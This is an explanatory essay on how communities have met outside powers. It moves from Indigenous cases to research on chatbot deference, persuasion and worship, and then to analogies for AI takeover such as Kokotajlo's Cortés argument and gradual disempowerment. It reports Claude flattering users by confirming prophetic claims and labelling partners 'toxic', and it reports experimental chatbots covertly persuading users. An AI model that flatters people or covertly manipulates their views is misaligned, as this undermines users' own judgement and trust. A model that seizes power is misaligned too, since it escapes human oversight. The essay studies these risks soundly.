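The Marubo plaintiffs dropped Yahoo from the case on 9 September, according to MyNewsLA's *NYT Wins Dismissal of Defamation, Other Claims in Amazonian Tribe Suit* (2025). A week later Judge Tiana Murillo dismissed the claims against the other two defendants under a California law that protects speech on public issues. Associated Press' *Judge Dismisses Indigenous Amazon Tribe's Lawsuit Against The New York Times* (2025) reports that she found the newspaper had not called the Marubo addicted. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they might turn to other courts or to international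 human rights bodies, but the dismissal is the latest known ruling. Although the Marubo could set hours for internet use in their own villages, they had no control over what other people read about them online.

### What makes a limit hold

North Sentinel's location makes it much easier to limit contact, because nobody has to pass through the island to get anywhere else. In the Amazon, by contrast, rivers serve as travel routes. *A model Indigenous territory in Brazil's Amazon seeks protection from criminal gangs* (Sá Pessoa, July 2026) describes traffickers moving into Ashaninka land along a cocaine route from Peru and hiding in the forest that the Ashaninka had protected. A police officer in the region said that the state recognised Indigenous territories but did not protect them continuously.

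Laws have worked best where the stronger side gave up little by obeying them. The regulation that protects North Sentinel also covers the Jarawa, another Andaman people, but a trunk road runs through their forest. India's Supreme Court ordered part of the road closed in 2002, but officials kept it open for years. In Peru, the pressure on isolated peoples comes from logging and other business, and in September 2026 the country faced a regional human rights court over claims that it had failed to protect them, according to the Associated Press's *Peru faces human rights court over protections for isolated Indigenous peoples* (2026).

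Courts can also order redress decades after the harm. In July 2026 a Brazilian judge gave the government 24 months to mark out land for the Tapayuna, whom officials had moved elsewhere around 1970. The judge also ordered 10 million reais in compensation and a public apology, though higher courts could still overturn the ruling (Barros 2026, *Justiça ordena demarcação de território indígena Tapayuna no MT*).

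Agreement within the group mattered most for the Marubo, because no outside authority enforced their internet hours. They agreed on a timetable even though Enoque and Alfredo were quarrelling so bitterly that Alfredo reported the people who delivered the antennas for entering the reserve without permission. It is unclear whether the villages still keep those hours. By September 2026, federal prosecutors were looking into other unauthorised visitors to the Javari Valley. Santos (2026), in *Entradas sem autorização no Vale do Javari expõem Marubo a riscos sanitários*, reports that the prosecutors were concerned about disease, danger to the valley's isolated groups and religious pressure on Marubo customs.

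## How people now respond to AI chatbots: deference, worship and persuasion

Unlike the Marubo with their shared antennas, most people use AI chatbots alone, on their own phones and laptops. By early 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 900 million users a week. Conversations with chatbots leave a written record, and researchers can run experiments with control groups, so the evidence about them is in some ways much better than any from Kealakekua Bay or Tenochtitlan.

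Research on how chatbots influence people is easy to misread, because a study that seems to be about values may measure opinions or habits instead. An opinion is a view on a particular question, such as whether the government should pay everyone a basic income. A habit is a usual way of doing something, such as writing an email. Values are the more general things a person cares about, and they can stay the same when someone changes their mind about basic income after learning what it costs. Experiments have clearly shown that chatbots can change opinions, at least for a while. There is weaker evidence on whether they change habits, and even weaker evidence on whether they change values.

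### Asking a chatbot who is right

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic. The study looked at how often a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to act against their own values, or cause "value judgment distortion", in which a person makes a moral judgement that does not reflect what they really care about. The paper's example is someone who values a local forest but, after talking to an AI system, comes to feel that economic needs matter more.

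A transcript seldom shows what a user cared about before the conversation began. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured only the potential for distortion, by looking for users who handed moral questions over to Claude. They used four levels:

- None: Claude helps the user work out their own values.
- Mild: the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion but keeps the final say.
- Moderate: the user regularly relies on Claude to decide what is right, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person".
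- Severe: the user hands over moral judgement systematically, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".

To protect users' privacy, AI models sorted the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out those where the issue was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest. In a test against human raters, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

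According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 2,100 had severe potential for value judgment distortion. Moderate potential was about ten times as common, and about 1 conversation in 70 had mild potential. Rates varied widely by subject. About 40 per cent of conversations involved software development, where few people need moral guidance. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion.

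In many of the moderate and severe cases, users described a quarrel or a partner and asked "am I wrong?" or "is this manipulation?" Claude called the other person "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told the user to leave, without asking what the user wanted from the relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. This is deference, but people also take such questions to friends, who may condemn the other person just as quickly. Sharma and colleagues could not compare asking Claude with asking a friend.

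### Users who call Claude "Master"

Sharma and colleagues also looked for authority projection, in which a user treats Claude as a superior or definitive authority. In a mild case, the user might say "you're the expert on this". In a severe one, the user treats Claude as a sovereign or a god and uses phrases such as "I submit to your wisdom completely". About 1 in 3,900 conversations was a severe case.

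Some users called Claude "Master", "Daddy", "goddess" or "Lord". They asked permission for routine decisions and described themselves as servants or possessions. But in the 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection, users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, less often as an owner or master, and even less often as a spiritual or divine figure.

Even these small numbers include some mistakes. The classifier also picked out users who made Claude call *them* "Master", the second-largest group. Other conversations included role-play and programming sessions with comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in the code. Severe authority projection was also more than twice as common as moderate, whereas severe cases were the rarest for everything else in the study. The classifier may have been reacting to the word "Master" more than to how users behaved. A title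 alone does not show what people believe, as with the name Lono in Hawaii.

Deference may still matter when it occurs. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, those with severe authority projection more often showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their values. The study cannot show that deference was the cause, since people in a crisis may be more likely both to defer and to act rashly.

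### Popular answers

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that was not their own, probably because those signs often included regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

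Companies use human ratings to train chatbots, so a chatbot could in principle learn to give the verdicts people enjoy. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented conversations and a scoring model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not make such verdicts much more or less common. Training on these scores would therefore not obviously make the problem worse, but it would not fix it.

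Among conversations that people rated, the share with potential for distortion rose over the period, particularly after May 2025. The cause is unclear. People may have become more comfortable asking Claude about their private lives, or the group of people leaving ratings may have changed.

In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because they saw each conversation on its own and could recognise a case only if the user said something revealing in it. Someone whose values had changed might not regret it, and so might never mention the change.

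### Churches, oracles and prophets

A few people have set out to worship AI. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015 to promote worship of a godhead based on AI. He closed it around the end of 2020. In 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reviving it and that a couple of thousand people were involved, though he is the only source for that figure. Levandowski founded the church seven years before ChatGPT came out, so, like the prophets of the cargo movements, he was preparing people for something that had not yet arrived.

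Many more people use chatbots for religion. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, cites press reports from 2025 that millions of people talk to chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even as deities. Most of this is probably not worship of AI. A Christian who questions a chatbot that speaks as Jesus may be using it much as earlier Christians used a book of daily devotions, and their god is still the Christian one.

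Sharma and colleagues found that in some conversations with Claude, users said they were prophets, shamans, divine beings or "starseeds" and asked Claude whether it was true. Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy", and the claims grew more elaborate with each reply. The users took the role of the god, which the usual story of first contact gives to the more advanced side, and Claude acted more like a priest or an oracle.

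Nobody has a good count of people who regard a chatbot as divine. Even if all 539 Claude conversations with moderate or severe authority projection had involved a divine role, they would make up only about 1 in 2,800 conversations. But if a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, about 26,000 of them would involve severe authority projection at the rate they found. Some of those would be jokes or errors, and one devoted user could account for dozens. The rate could be higher on other chatbots, because people who want a spiritual companion may prefer them to Claude.

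### Believers who ask for advice

Religious leaders have mostly been wary of AI. In 2025 the Vatican cautioned against putting things people have made in the place of God, and Pope Leo XIV has since warned against treating AI as an oracle. An AI "priest" that appeared on Catholic.com in 2024 lost its clerical title within two days because of a strong backlash. Earlier experiments found that exposure to robot preachers weakened people's religious commitment.

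Ordinary believers seem to be less wary. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 American adults in two rounds in 2025 and found that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlation was 0.31 in the first round and 0.33 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

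The main reason appears to be that religious people ask for moral advice more often in general, and they seem to have added chatbots to the many sources they already used. Zheng and colleagues asked how often people consulted thirteen other sources of advice that were neither AI nor religious. This frequency accounted for more of the link than anything else they measured.

A second factor was how much people saw chatbots as trusted moral authorities. More religious people tended to rate them higher on this, so these surveys give no evidence that believers personally distrust the chatbots they consult. In the second survey, however, this difference was no longer clear once the researchers controlled for age, politics and the other background factors. The researchers had also expected that religious people might be more likely to see chatbots as having minds. People who saw them this way did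 consult them more, but this belief explained nothing further once the other factors were in the model, so reverence for AI is an unlikely explanation.

Surveys like these cannot show whether religion causes people to consult chatbots. Zheng and colleagues also did not ask whether people followed the chatbot's advice, and someone who consulted a chatbot may also have asked a pastor and followed the pastor's advice instead.

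### What one conversation can do

Persuasion is easier to study than worship because researchers can randomly assign who hears which argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' ratings, compared with a neutral chat about something else.

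| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Laypeople chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament for laypeople | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had many advantages. They included four world champions, and they chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

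The AI systems won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. People who made more factual claims were also more persuasive, so the effect does not seem to depend on awe of a machine. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were very poor at telling when their partner was making things up.

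In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while an AI system increased it by 21 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving to the charity.

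### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers had paid all these people to discuss a policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, recruited voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and paid them to use it for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

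For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot. At the end, one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points. A more sensitive measure based on three questions detected a covert effect about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

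Most people heard very little of the covert argument. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did mention it, it typically used about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest, so passing remarks may be a weak way to change someone's mind. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it.

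The gap between 21 points and 1 point probably overstates the lasting difference. Velez and colleagues measured the 21 points immediately after the conversation, but many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks before they were measured. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg's experiments, about 3 points would remain after several months.

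Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it, so they would expect covert argument to have even less effect on a subject like abortion. But they only gave the chatbot an instruction. A company that trained a model to persuade, or told it to argue more forcefully, might change people's views more, though more users would probably notice.

The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, whereas people who asked Claude "am I wrong?" invited its judgement. If chatbots do influence people's morals, they may do so mostly when users ask for a judgement, and much less through unsolicited remarks.

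### Writing more like an American

A program that completes people's sentences has a chance to influence them whenever they type. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English, about a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks off. A randomly chosen 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and could accept each one by pressing a key. The rest wrote unaided.

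The suggestions tended to reflect Western preferences, often naming pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. The Indians still relied on them more than the Americans did, with suggestions making up an average of 53 per cent of the text in their finished pieces, against 42 per cent for the Americans. The Indians also had to correct the suggestions slightly more often. Both groups finished about a third faster than people writing unaided, but the Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

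With the suggestions on, the Indians wrote more like the Americans. They were more likely to name Western things, such as foods, and Agarwal and colleagues found that they described even Indian food and festivals as a Westerner might. This resembles Toynbee's claim that a foreign tool brings foreign ways, although the influence here is unusually direct because the tool supplied the words.

The experiment was small, with only 24 Indians in the unaided group, and the participants were doing paid piecework. Someone who let the program write that she loved pizza may just have wanted to finish. Agarwal and colleagues also gave everyone a questionnaire about their values, but they used it to check that the two nationalities differed, which they did on eight of the ten values. The experiment therefore shows a change in what people wrote while the suggestions were on the screen. It doesn't show whether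 the change continued after the suggestions were turned off, as a change of habit would.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that writers with an AI assistant stopped searching their own memories for ideas and instead judged and developed the ones the assistant offered. This could become a habit, and people who worked that way every day might get out of practice at coming up with their own ideas, but only a much longer study could establish that.

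### Moral judgements two weeks later

A small experiment in Hong Kong came closer to testing values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly meant to change their ratings, and four with one that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts the person had rated above 5 and for strictness on those rated below 5.

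When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to that result. Ratings of the neutral scenarios hardly changed. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings were not reliably different from those given right after the conversation.

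A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction chance would have moved them anyway. Someone who gives an act 8 out of 9 one day is likely to give it a somewhat lower score the next, and someone who gives it a 2 is likely to go higher. The neutral scenarios are only a partial check on this, because their ratings started near the middle of the scale on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out chance as the explanation, but an experiment that chose the direction at random would be more convincing.

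People's views on punishment were also less affected. They shifted slightly immediately after the conversations, but the overall difference from the neutral scenarios had disappeared two weeks later. Someone who had really come to think favouritism less wrong would probably want a lighter punishment for it. People may therefore have remembered a particular argument about a particular manager without changing what they hold to be good or forbidden. Teng and colleagues did not test whether the new judgements carried over to acts that had not been discussed, or to people's behaviour.

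The Hong Kong experiment recruited everyone through one university's mailing lists and advertisements, so it cannot show whether people in different societies respond differently. Agarwal and colleagues compared two countries but did not follow anyone over time. A better test would follow people in several countries for months, with and without a chatbot, and ask about moral questions the chatbot had never raised.

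## Do these cases tell us how humans would respond to powerful AI?

Companies can retrain today's chatbots or switch them off, but people who worry about far more powerful AI often imagine it outside human control. Another country or company might have built it, its makers might have lost control of it, or it might have come from an extraterrestrial civilization. The historical cases are most useful for the first possibility and least useful for the last.

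### Outside whose control?

Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot already depends on AI that somebody else built. The Yir Yoront were in a similar position with steel axes, and so was Japan with steamships. In both cases the effects depended largely on who owned the technology, whom they gave it to and what they wanted in return. People in both societies could at least try to bargain with the owners, learn from them or refuse to trade.

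If the makers lose control of an AI system, there may be nobody to bargain with except the system itself. Cortés is a rough precedent, since he defeated the soldiers his own side sent to arrest him. But a Mexica noble could understand his desire for gold, land and his king's approval, while an AI system might pursue something much stranger.

An AI from another civilization, arriving by radio message or probe, would most resemble a first meeting with strangers, because neither side would know the other's language. But a radio message would not bring trade, marriages, infections or soldiers, which caused most of the changes in the historical cases.

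The astronomer Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, suggests that in AI people have already made "what is effectively an alien intelligence". That may fairly describe how differently AI systems work from human minds, but people trained them on human writing, so they are not strangers in the way that Cook was.

### Warnings from the space age

The idea of using past contacts to predict how people would respond to a superior intelligence is older than modern AI. In 1959, NASA asked the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, to plan research on how space exploration might affect society. The resulting report was *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs* (Michael, Baranson and colleagues, 1960).

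Only about two of the 186 pages in the Brookings Institution's report to NASA dealt with the discovery of extraterrestrial life, according to the institution's *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*. The report's best-known passage, reprinted in Gizmodo's *The Brookings Institution Gave NASA Advice About Extraterrestrial Life*, says that many societies that were sure of their place in the universe disintegrated when they had to deal with unfamiliar ones. It adds that most of the survivors had to accept "changes in values and attitudes and behavior".

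The passage doesn't name any of these societies. It also treats changed values as something societies had to accept to survive. That fits Japan fairly well but not Edward River, where people kept many of their beliefs and still suffered badly. The report was more cautious than this passage suggests. Michael and colleagues wrote that they were posing questions, not making predictions. They left out face-to-face meetings with extraterrestrials because these would change the world too much for research to be worth planning. They also thought that news of a distant civilization might unite humanity or become one more fact of life.

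Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, quotes the same passage alongside the psychologist Carl Jung's warning that superior beings would leave people "without dreams", with aspirations so outdated that they would give up. Freitas also reports the opposite view, that contact might set off a renaissance, since Toynbee thought that civilizations rose by responding to hard challenges. The historian William McNeill argued that meetings with strangers had driven most historical change, but he thought that failures were probably far more common than successes and had left fewer records. If McNeill was right, historians will tend to underestimate how badly such meetings usually went.

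Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, describe a much wider range of scenarios, from friendly advice on mathematics to an invasion. Two involve AI or something like it. In one, a well-meaning civilization accidentally releases an AI that its makers cannot control, and the AI destroys humanity while pursuing some other goal. In the other, a message from space works like a computer virus or persuades people to build a dangerous device.

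Baum and colleagues also consider a scenario in which friendly contact with extraterrestrials demoralises people until their society collapses. In support, they claim that contact between a modern society and a "stone age culture" usually ends in the latter's demise. Sharp expected the same on Cape York, but Taylor found little sign of it there, and the Siane took up steel without collapsing. Baum and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of their scenarios is, and they warn that extraterrestrials might be nothing like what human experience suggests.

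Harrison makes a more modest version of the demoralisation argument in *Social Comparison, Identity, and Self-Esteem*. He thought people might feel helpless if a superior civilisation solved their problems for them or gave them technology they did not understand. They might also abandon their own culture for a poor imitation of the visitors', which he called "cargo culture". That phrase is unfair to Tanna, where the cargo movement ended up defending local custom. The point about helplessness seems more useful, because it does not depend on aliens and psychologists could look for such helplessness now in people who rely heavily on AI at work.

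In a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger asked whether humanity, faced with AI, might go the way of the Incas, who in his account could not comprehend Spanish culture. But the Incas understood the Spaniards well enough to use them in a civil war. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards installed as a puppet ruler, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Incas' worst mistake was a narrower one, when Atahualpa let Pizarro come close because he misjudged what such a small party would dare to do.

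### Cortés as a model for AI

The most detailed argument of this kind is about power and hardly touches on values. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked how large an advantage an AI system would need to take over the world. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), he concluded that a fairly small one might be enough.

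Cortés landed with about 500 men, and Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand men when he set out to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. All three knew little about the places they attacked and were quarrelling with other Spaniards or Portuguese. Albuquerque's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did.

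Kokotajlo thought the invaders succeeded because of their skill in strategy and diplomacy as well as their weapons. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thought the invaders had gained their skill by practice. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for about a century.

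Kokotajlo inferred that AI could take over without miraculous inventions or a war of humans against robots. One group of people might take advice from AI systems and defeat a group that did not, and by the end the AI systems might hold the real power.

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease had done much more than Spanish skill to destroy the American empires. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. He pointed out that no epidemic had helped Albuquerque. He also argued that even after losing nine-tenths of its people, an empire would still have vastly outnumbered the invaders. His critics replied that a society with such losses could hardly function.

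That exchange does not settle how much disease mattered in Mexico, where the population fell over a century of repeated epidemics and was still large in 1521. Disease probably mattered more in Peru, where Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo's best reply to the argument about disease is Albuquerque's conquests. But he was taking ports, which is easier than ruling an empire, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

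The local allies are a bigger problem. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521 had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors. A huge coalition won the war, and a small part of it took control afterwards. Kokotajlo counts the alliances as evidence of Spanish skill, and asks why no local ruler managed to divide the Spaniards and take control instead. Part of the answer is probably that Cortés could replace his losses by ship from overseas, while the Tlaxcalans could not recruit in Spain. The equivalent for an AI system would be a supply of electricity and computer chips that nobody could cut off, but people currently control those supplies.

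Kokotajlo's cases show that a small force can sometimes win, which is all he claimed, but they give little evidence of how often. He denied choosing only the cases that suited him, and wrote that the conquistadors had not made many failed attempts. But Ojeda lost his settlement within three months, and the Florida expeditions of Cabeza de Vaca's party and Soto both failed.

The alliances are also the part of the analogy most relevant to AI today. The Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they wanted to beat the Mexica, not because they admired the Spaniards or wanted their religion. A political party, a company or an army might likewise adopt powerful AI to beat a rival and later find that it could not do without the AI. But the Nahuas ignored the friars for years after the conquest, so even a complete takeover would leave open whether people's values would change.

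### The trouble with a single analogy

In *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2006) examined how scientists use history in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. She found that they were more likely than historians or anthropologists to rely on one analogy instead of comparing many cultures. They also drew on "master narratives", simplified stories of how civilization rose or where it is going. She suspected that some graphs of human progress were made by starting with a curve and then picking events to fit it. She did not think scientists should leave the subject to others, because she saw the two approaches as complementary.

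The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, advised against alerting aliens to our existence, citing what happened to Native Americans after Columbus arrived. According to The Space Review, Denning considers such episodes a poor model for contact with extraterrestrials. Djorgovski argues that nearly all imagined aliens are projections of human history. H. G. Wells, for instance, meant *The War of the Worlds* partly as a comment on imperialism. People who fear a Martian-style conquest may therefore be drawing on European history that they absorbed through fiction.

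Denning's advice to compare cultures is sound, because a single case can mislead forecasters. Anyone who knew only how steel axes affected rank among the Yir Yoront would have made the wrong prediction about the Siane. Comparing the two societies shows that it is more useful to ask who received the axes first, and it makes sense to ask the same about AI.

### How AI differs from a foreign ship

People make AI, so they can in principle decide what it should be like before anyone has to live with it, whereas Hawaiians had no influence over what sort of captain Britain sent. But only a few companies and governments get to make that decision. For most of the world, a model trained in California is as much somebody else's product as the mission's axes were on Cape York. People do know that companies build AI, while villagers on the Gulf of Papua never saw a factory. That knowledge should make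 it harder to mistake an AI system for a returning ancestor, though some people have still worshipped AI.

AI also learns from human writing. A chatbot can explain itself in the user's language, so misunderstandings like the one over *cielo* are less likely. This also makes it better able to influence people. The friars in Mexico had to preach in Nahuatl words whose older meanings they only partly understood. A chatbot has already been trained on how its users talk about God, shame or family, but its training may have included more writing from some societies than from others.

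*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI as both reflecting a culture and changing it. Researchers can use AI to measure what a society thinks, but people in that society also talk to the same kind of system and are influenced by it. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that this makes a culture's future harder to predict even as measurements of its present state improve. If so, it will also become harder to check a historical analogy in the usual way, by watching what happens and comparing it with the past case.

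A third difference is that the makers of an AI system can change it after people have started using it, whereas nobody could change Cortés in this way. If a model flatters people or gives bad moral advice, the company can try to correct it for all its users at once. It can also make the model worse for all of them, and users have little say in either case. A school or hospital that depends on one company's AI might be as reluctant to protest as the converts who feared losing the Jesuits' forge. This difference disappears if the makers have lost control of the model or have released it for anyone to download and keep.

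AI is also entering daily life a little at a time, more like steel among the Siane than Perry's warships in Japan. The warships were an obvious emergency for Japan's rulers, and people could see that a decision was necessary. Slow arrival gives people time to adjust and notice mistakes, but it also means that they make many choices by default, because no single new use of AI seems important enough to argue about. The Marubo were able to agree on hours for internet use partly because the antennas had arrived together and disrupted their villages at once.

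The historical record is too pessimistic a guide to AI in some ways and too optimistic in others. AI doesn't spread smallpox, so we can't use the death tolls that followed contact in the Americas to predict what it will do. But Cook needed pigs and fresh water, the Spaniards needed allies and labourers, and the Leahys needed carriers, which gave local people some influence even when they were badly outgunned. The cattlemen on Cape York mainly wanted the land, so the people who lived there had much less to bargain with. A powerful AI might not need human help for long, in which case people would have little to bargain with either.

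### Drift without conquest or worship

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory around that last problem, the danger that humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen even if AI improved slowly and no system ever tried to seize power. The paper argues that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without human workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled these roles, people would lose much of their bargaining power even if every law stayed the same.

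In their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues borrow an idea from the study of cultural evolution. Recipes, songs, moral rules and political ideas all compete for people's attention, and each survives only if people learn it and pass it on. Many harmful ideas have spread, but an idea that ruined the community that held it tended to die out with that community, because ideas depended on people to carry them.

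AI could remove the limit in several steps. People would first use it because it was cheap, patient and good at tailoring stories or advice to each person. As more conversation and entertainment passed through AI, anyone who avoided it would miss out. AI systems would come to write much of what people read, choose who saw it and learn from one another's output. An idea could then spread because AI systems copied it easily, whether or not it helped people.

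Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online and journalists wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney ended up in later models' training data. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it had become a piece of culture that machines could reproduce unusually easily.

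Another worry is that AI could produce and test new ideas much faster than people could develop resistance to them. Societies have learned to recognise spam and some kinds of propaganda, but only slowly. Kulveit and colleagues call this learned resistance "cultural antibodies". AI might lead to more addictive entertainment or more extreme ideologies, even if its makers only wanted to please their users.

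In the milder outcome, human culture might flourish while losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have new tools and wider audiences but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. In the extreme outcome, AI systems would produce culture mainly for each other, and people would neither understand it nor benefit from it.

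The comparison describes a possible result, but not how it would happen. Indigenous peoples in North America lost their influence largely through war, disease, broken treaties and the loss of their land, so their history cannot show that a culture can become marginal without conquest. The Siane come closer to showing this, since foreign goods changed what they wanted before foreigners ruled them, but Siane men and women were still making all the decisions.

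There are also reasons to doubt the mechanism. Denning notes that many scholars reject the use of biological evolution to explain societies, and an idea is not a parasite with a life cycle. It is also unclear who would pay for a culture that no human wanted, since running AI costs money and somebody must either own the systems or give them money to spend. If people remain the owners, the result might instead be a culture that serves a few rich humans, which would be bad but more familiar than one that serves no humans.

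People can also hold power without working, as pensioners and shareholders do now through votes and property. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such rights last only while governments have reasons to respect them, and that a state living on taxes from AI companies would have fewer such reasons. This warning about incentives seems right, but countries with large oil revenues differ a good deal in how they treat their citizens, so the outcome is not fixed when a state stops depending on its people.

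The hardest objection for Kulveit and colleagues is that if each person had a capable and loyal AI adviser, it could point out that human influence was shrinking and help people organise against it. They reply that making individual systems obedient is not enough, because competition would still reward companies and countries that removed people from decisions. For example, a loyal adviser might honestly tell a manager that keeping human staff would bankrupt the firm. Whether people could agree on rules to prevent this is a political question, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan.

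Their theory predicts that the share of US GDP paid to workers will fall as AI takes over more work. They note that this share has been about 60 per cent for more than a century. A small fall in one country could have other causes, and nobody has a comparable figure for culture.

### Should people defer to wiser minds?

Most of these writers assume that people should want to keep their own values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less sure. In his draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he argues that minds much more powerful than ours probably exist, and he calls them the "cosmic host". They might be distant civilizations, superintelligent AI systems, gods, or beings running our world as a computer simulation. He thinks such minds may have developed shared norms, much as countries have, and that people may have reasons to respect those norms.

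Some of these reasons are prudential, since the host might one day affect us, and others are moral. Bostrom compares humanity to a guest in someone's house, or to a traveller in a train's sleeping compartment where everyone else wants the window open. Both ought to show some consideration even if they are strong enough to get their way. He also asks why a single species with a "troubled history" should be better at finding moral truth than minds that surpass it in nearly every other kind of knowledge.

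He concludes that any superintelligence people build should be a good "cosmic citizen", modest and cooperative towards others. Insisting that human norms must always prevail might be arrogant. It does not follow that people should obey the first powerful AI, because that system could be as mistaken about the host's norms as its makers are.

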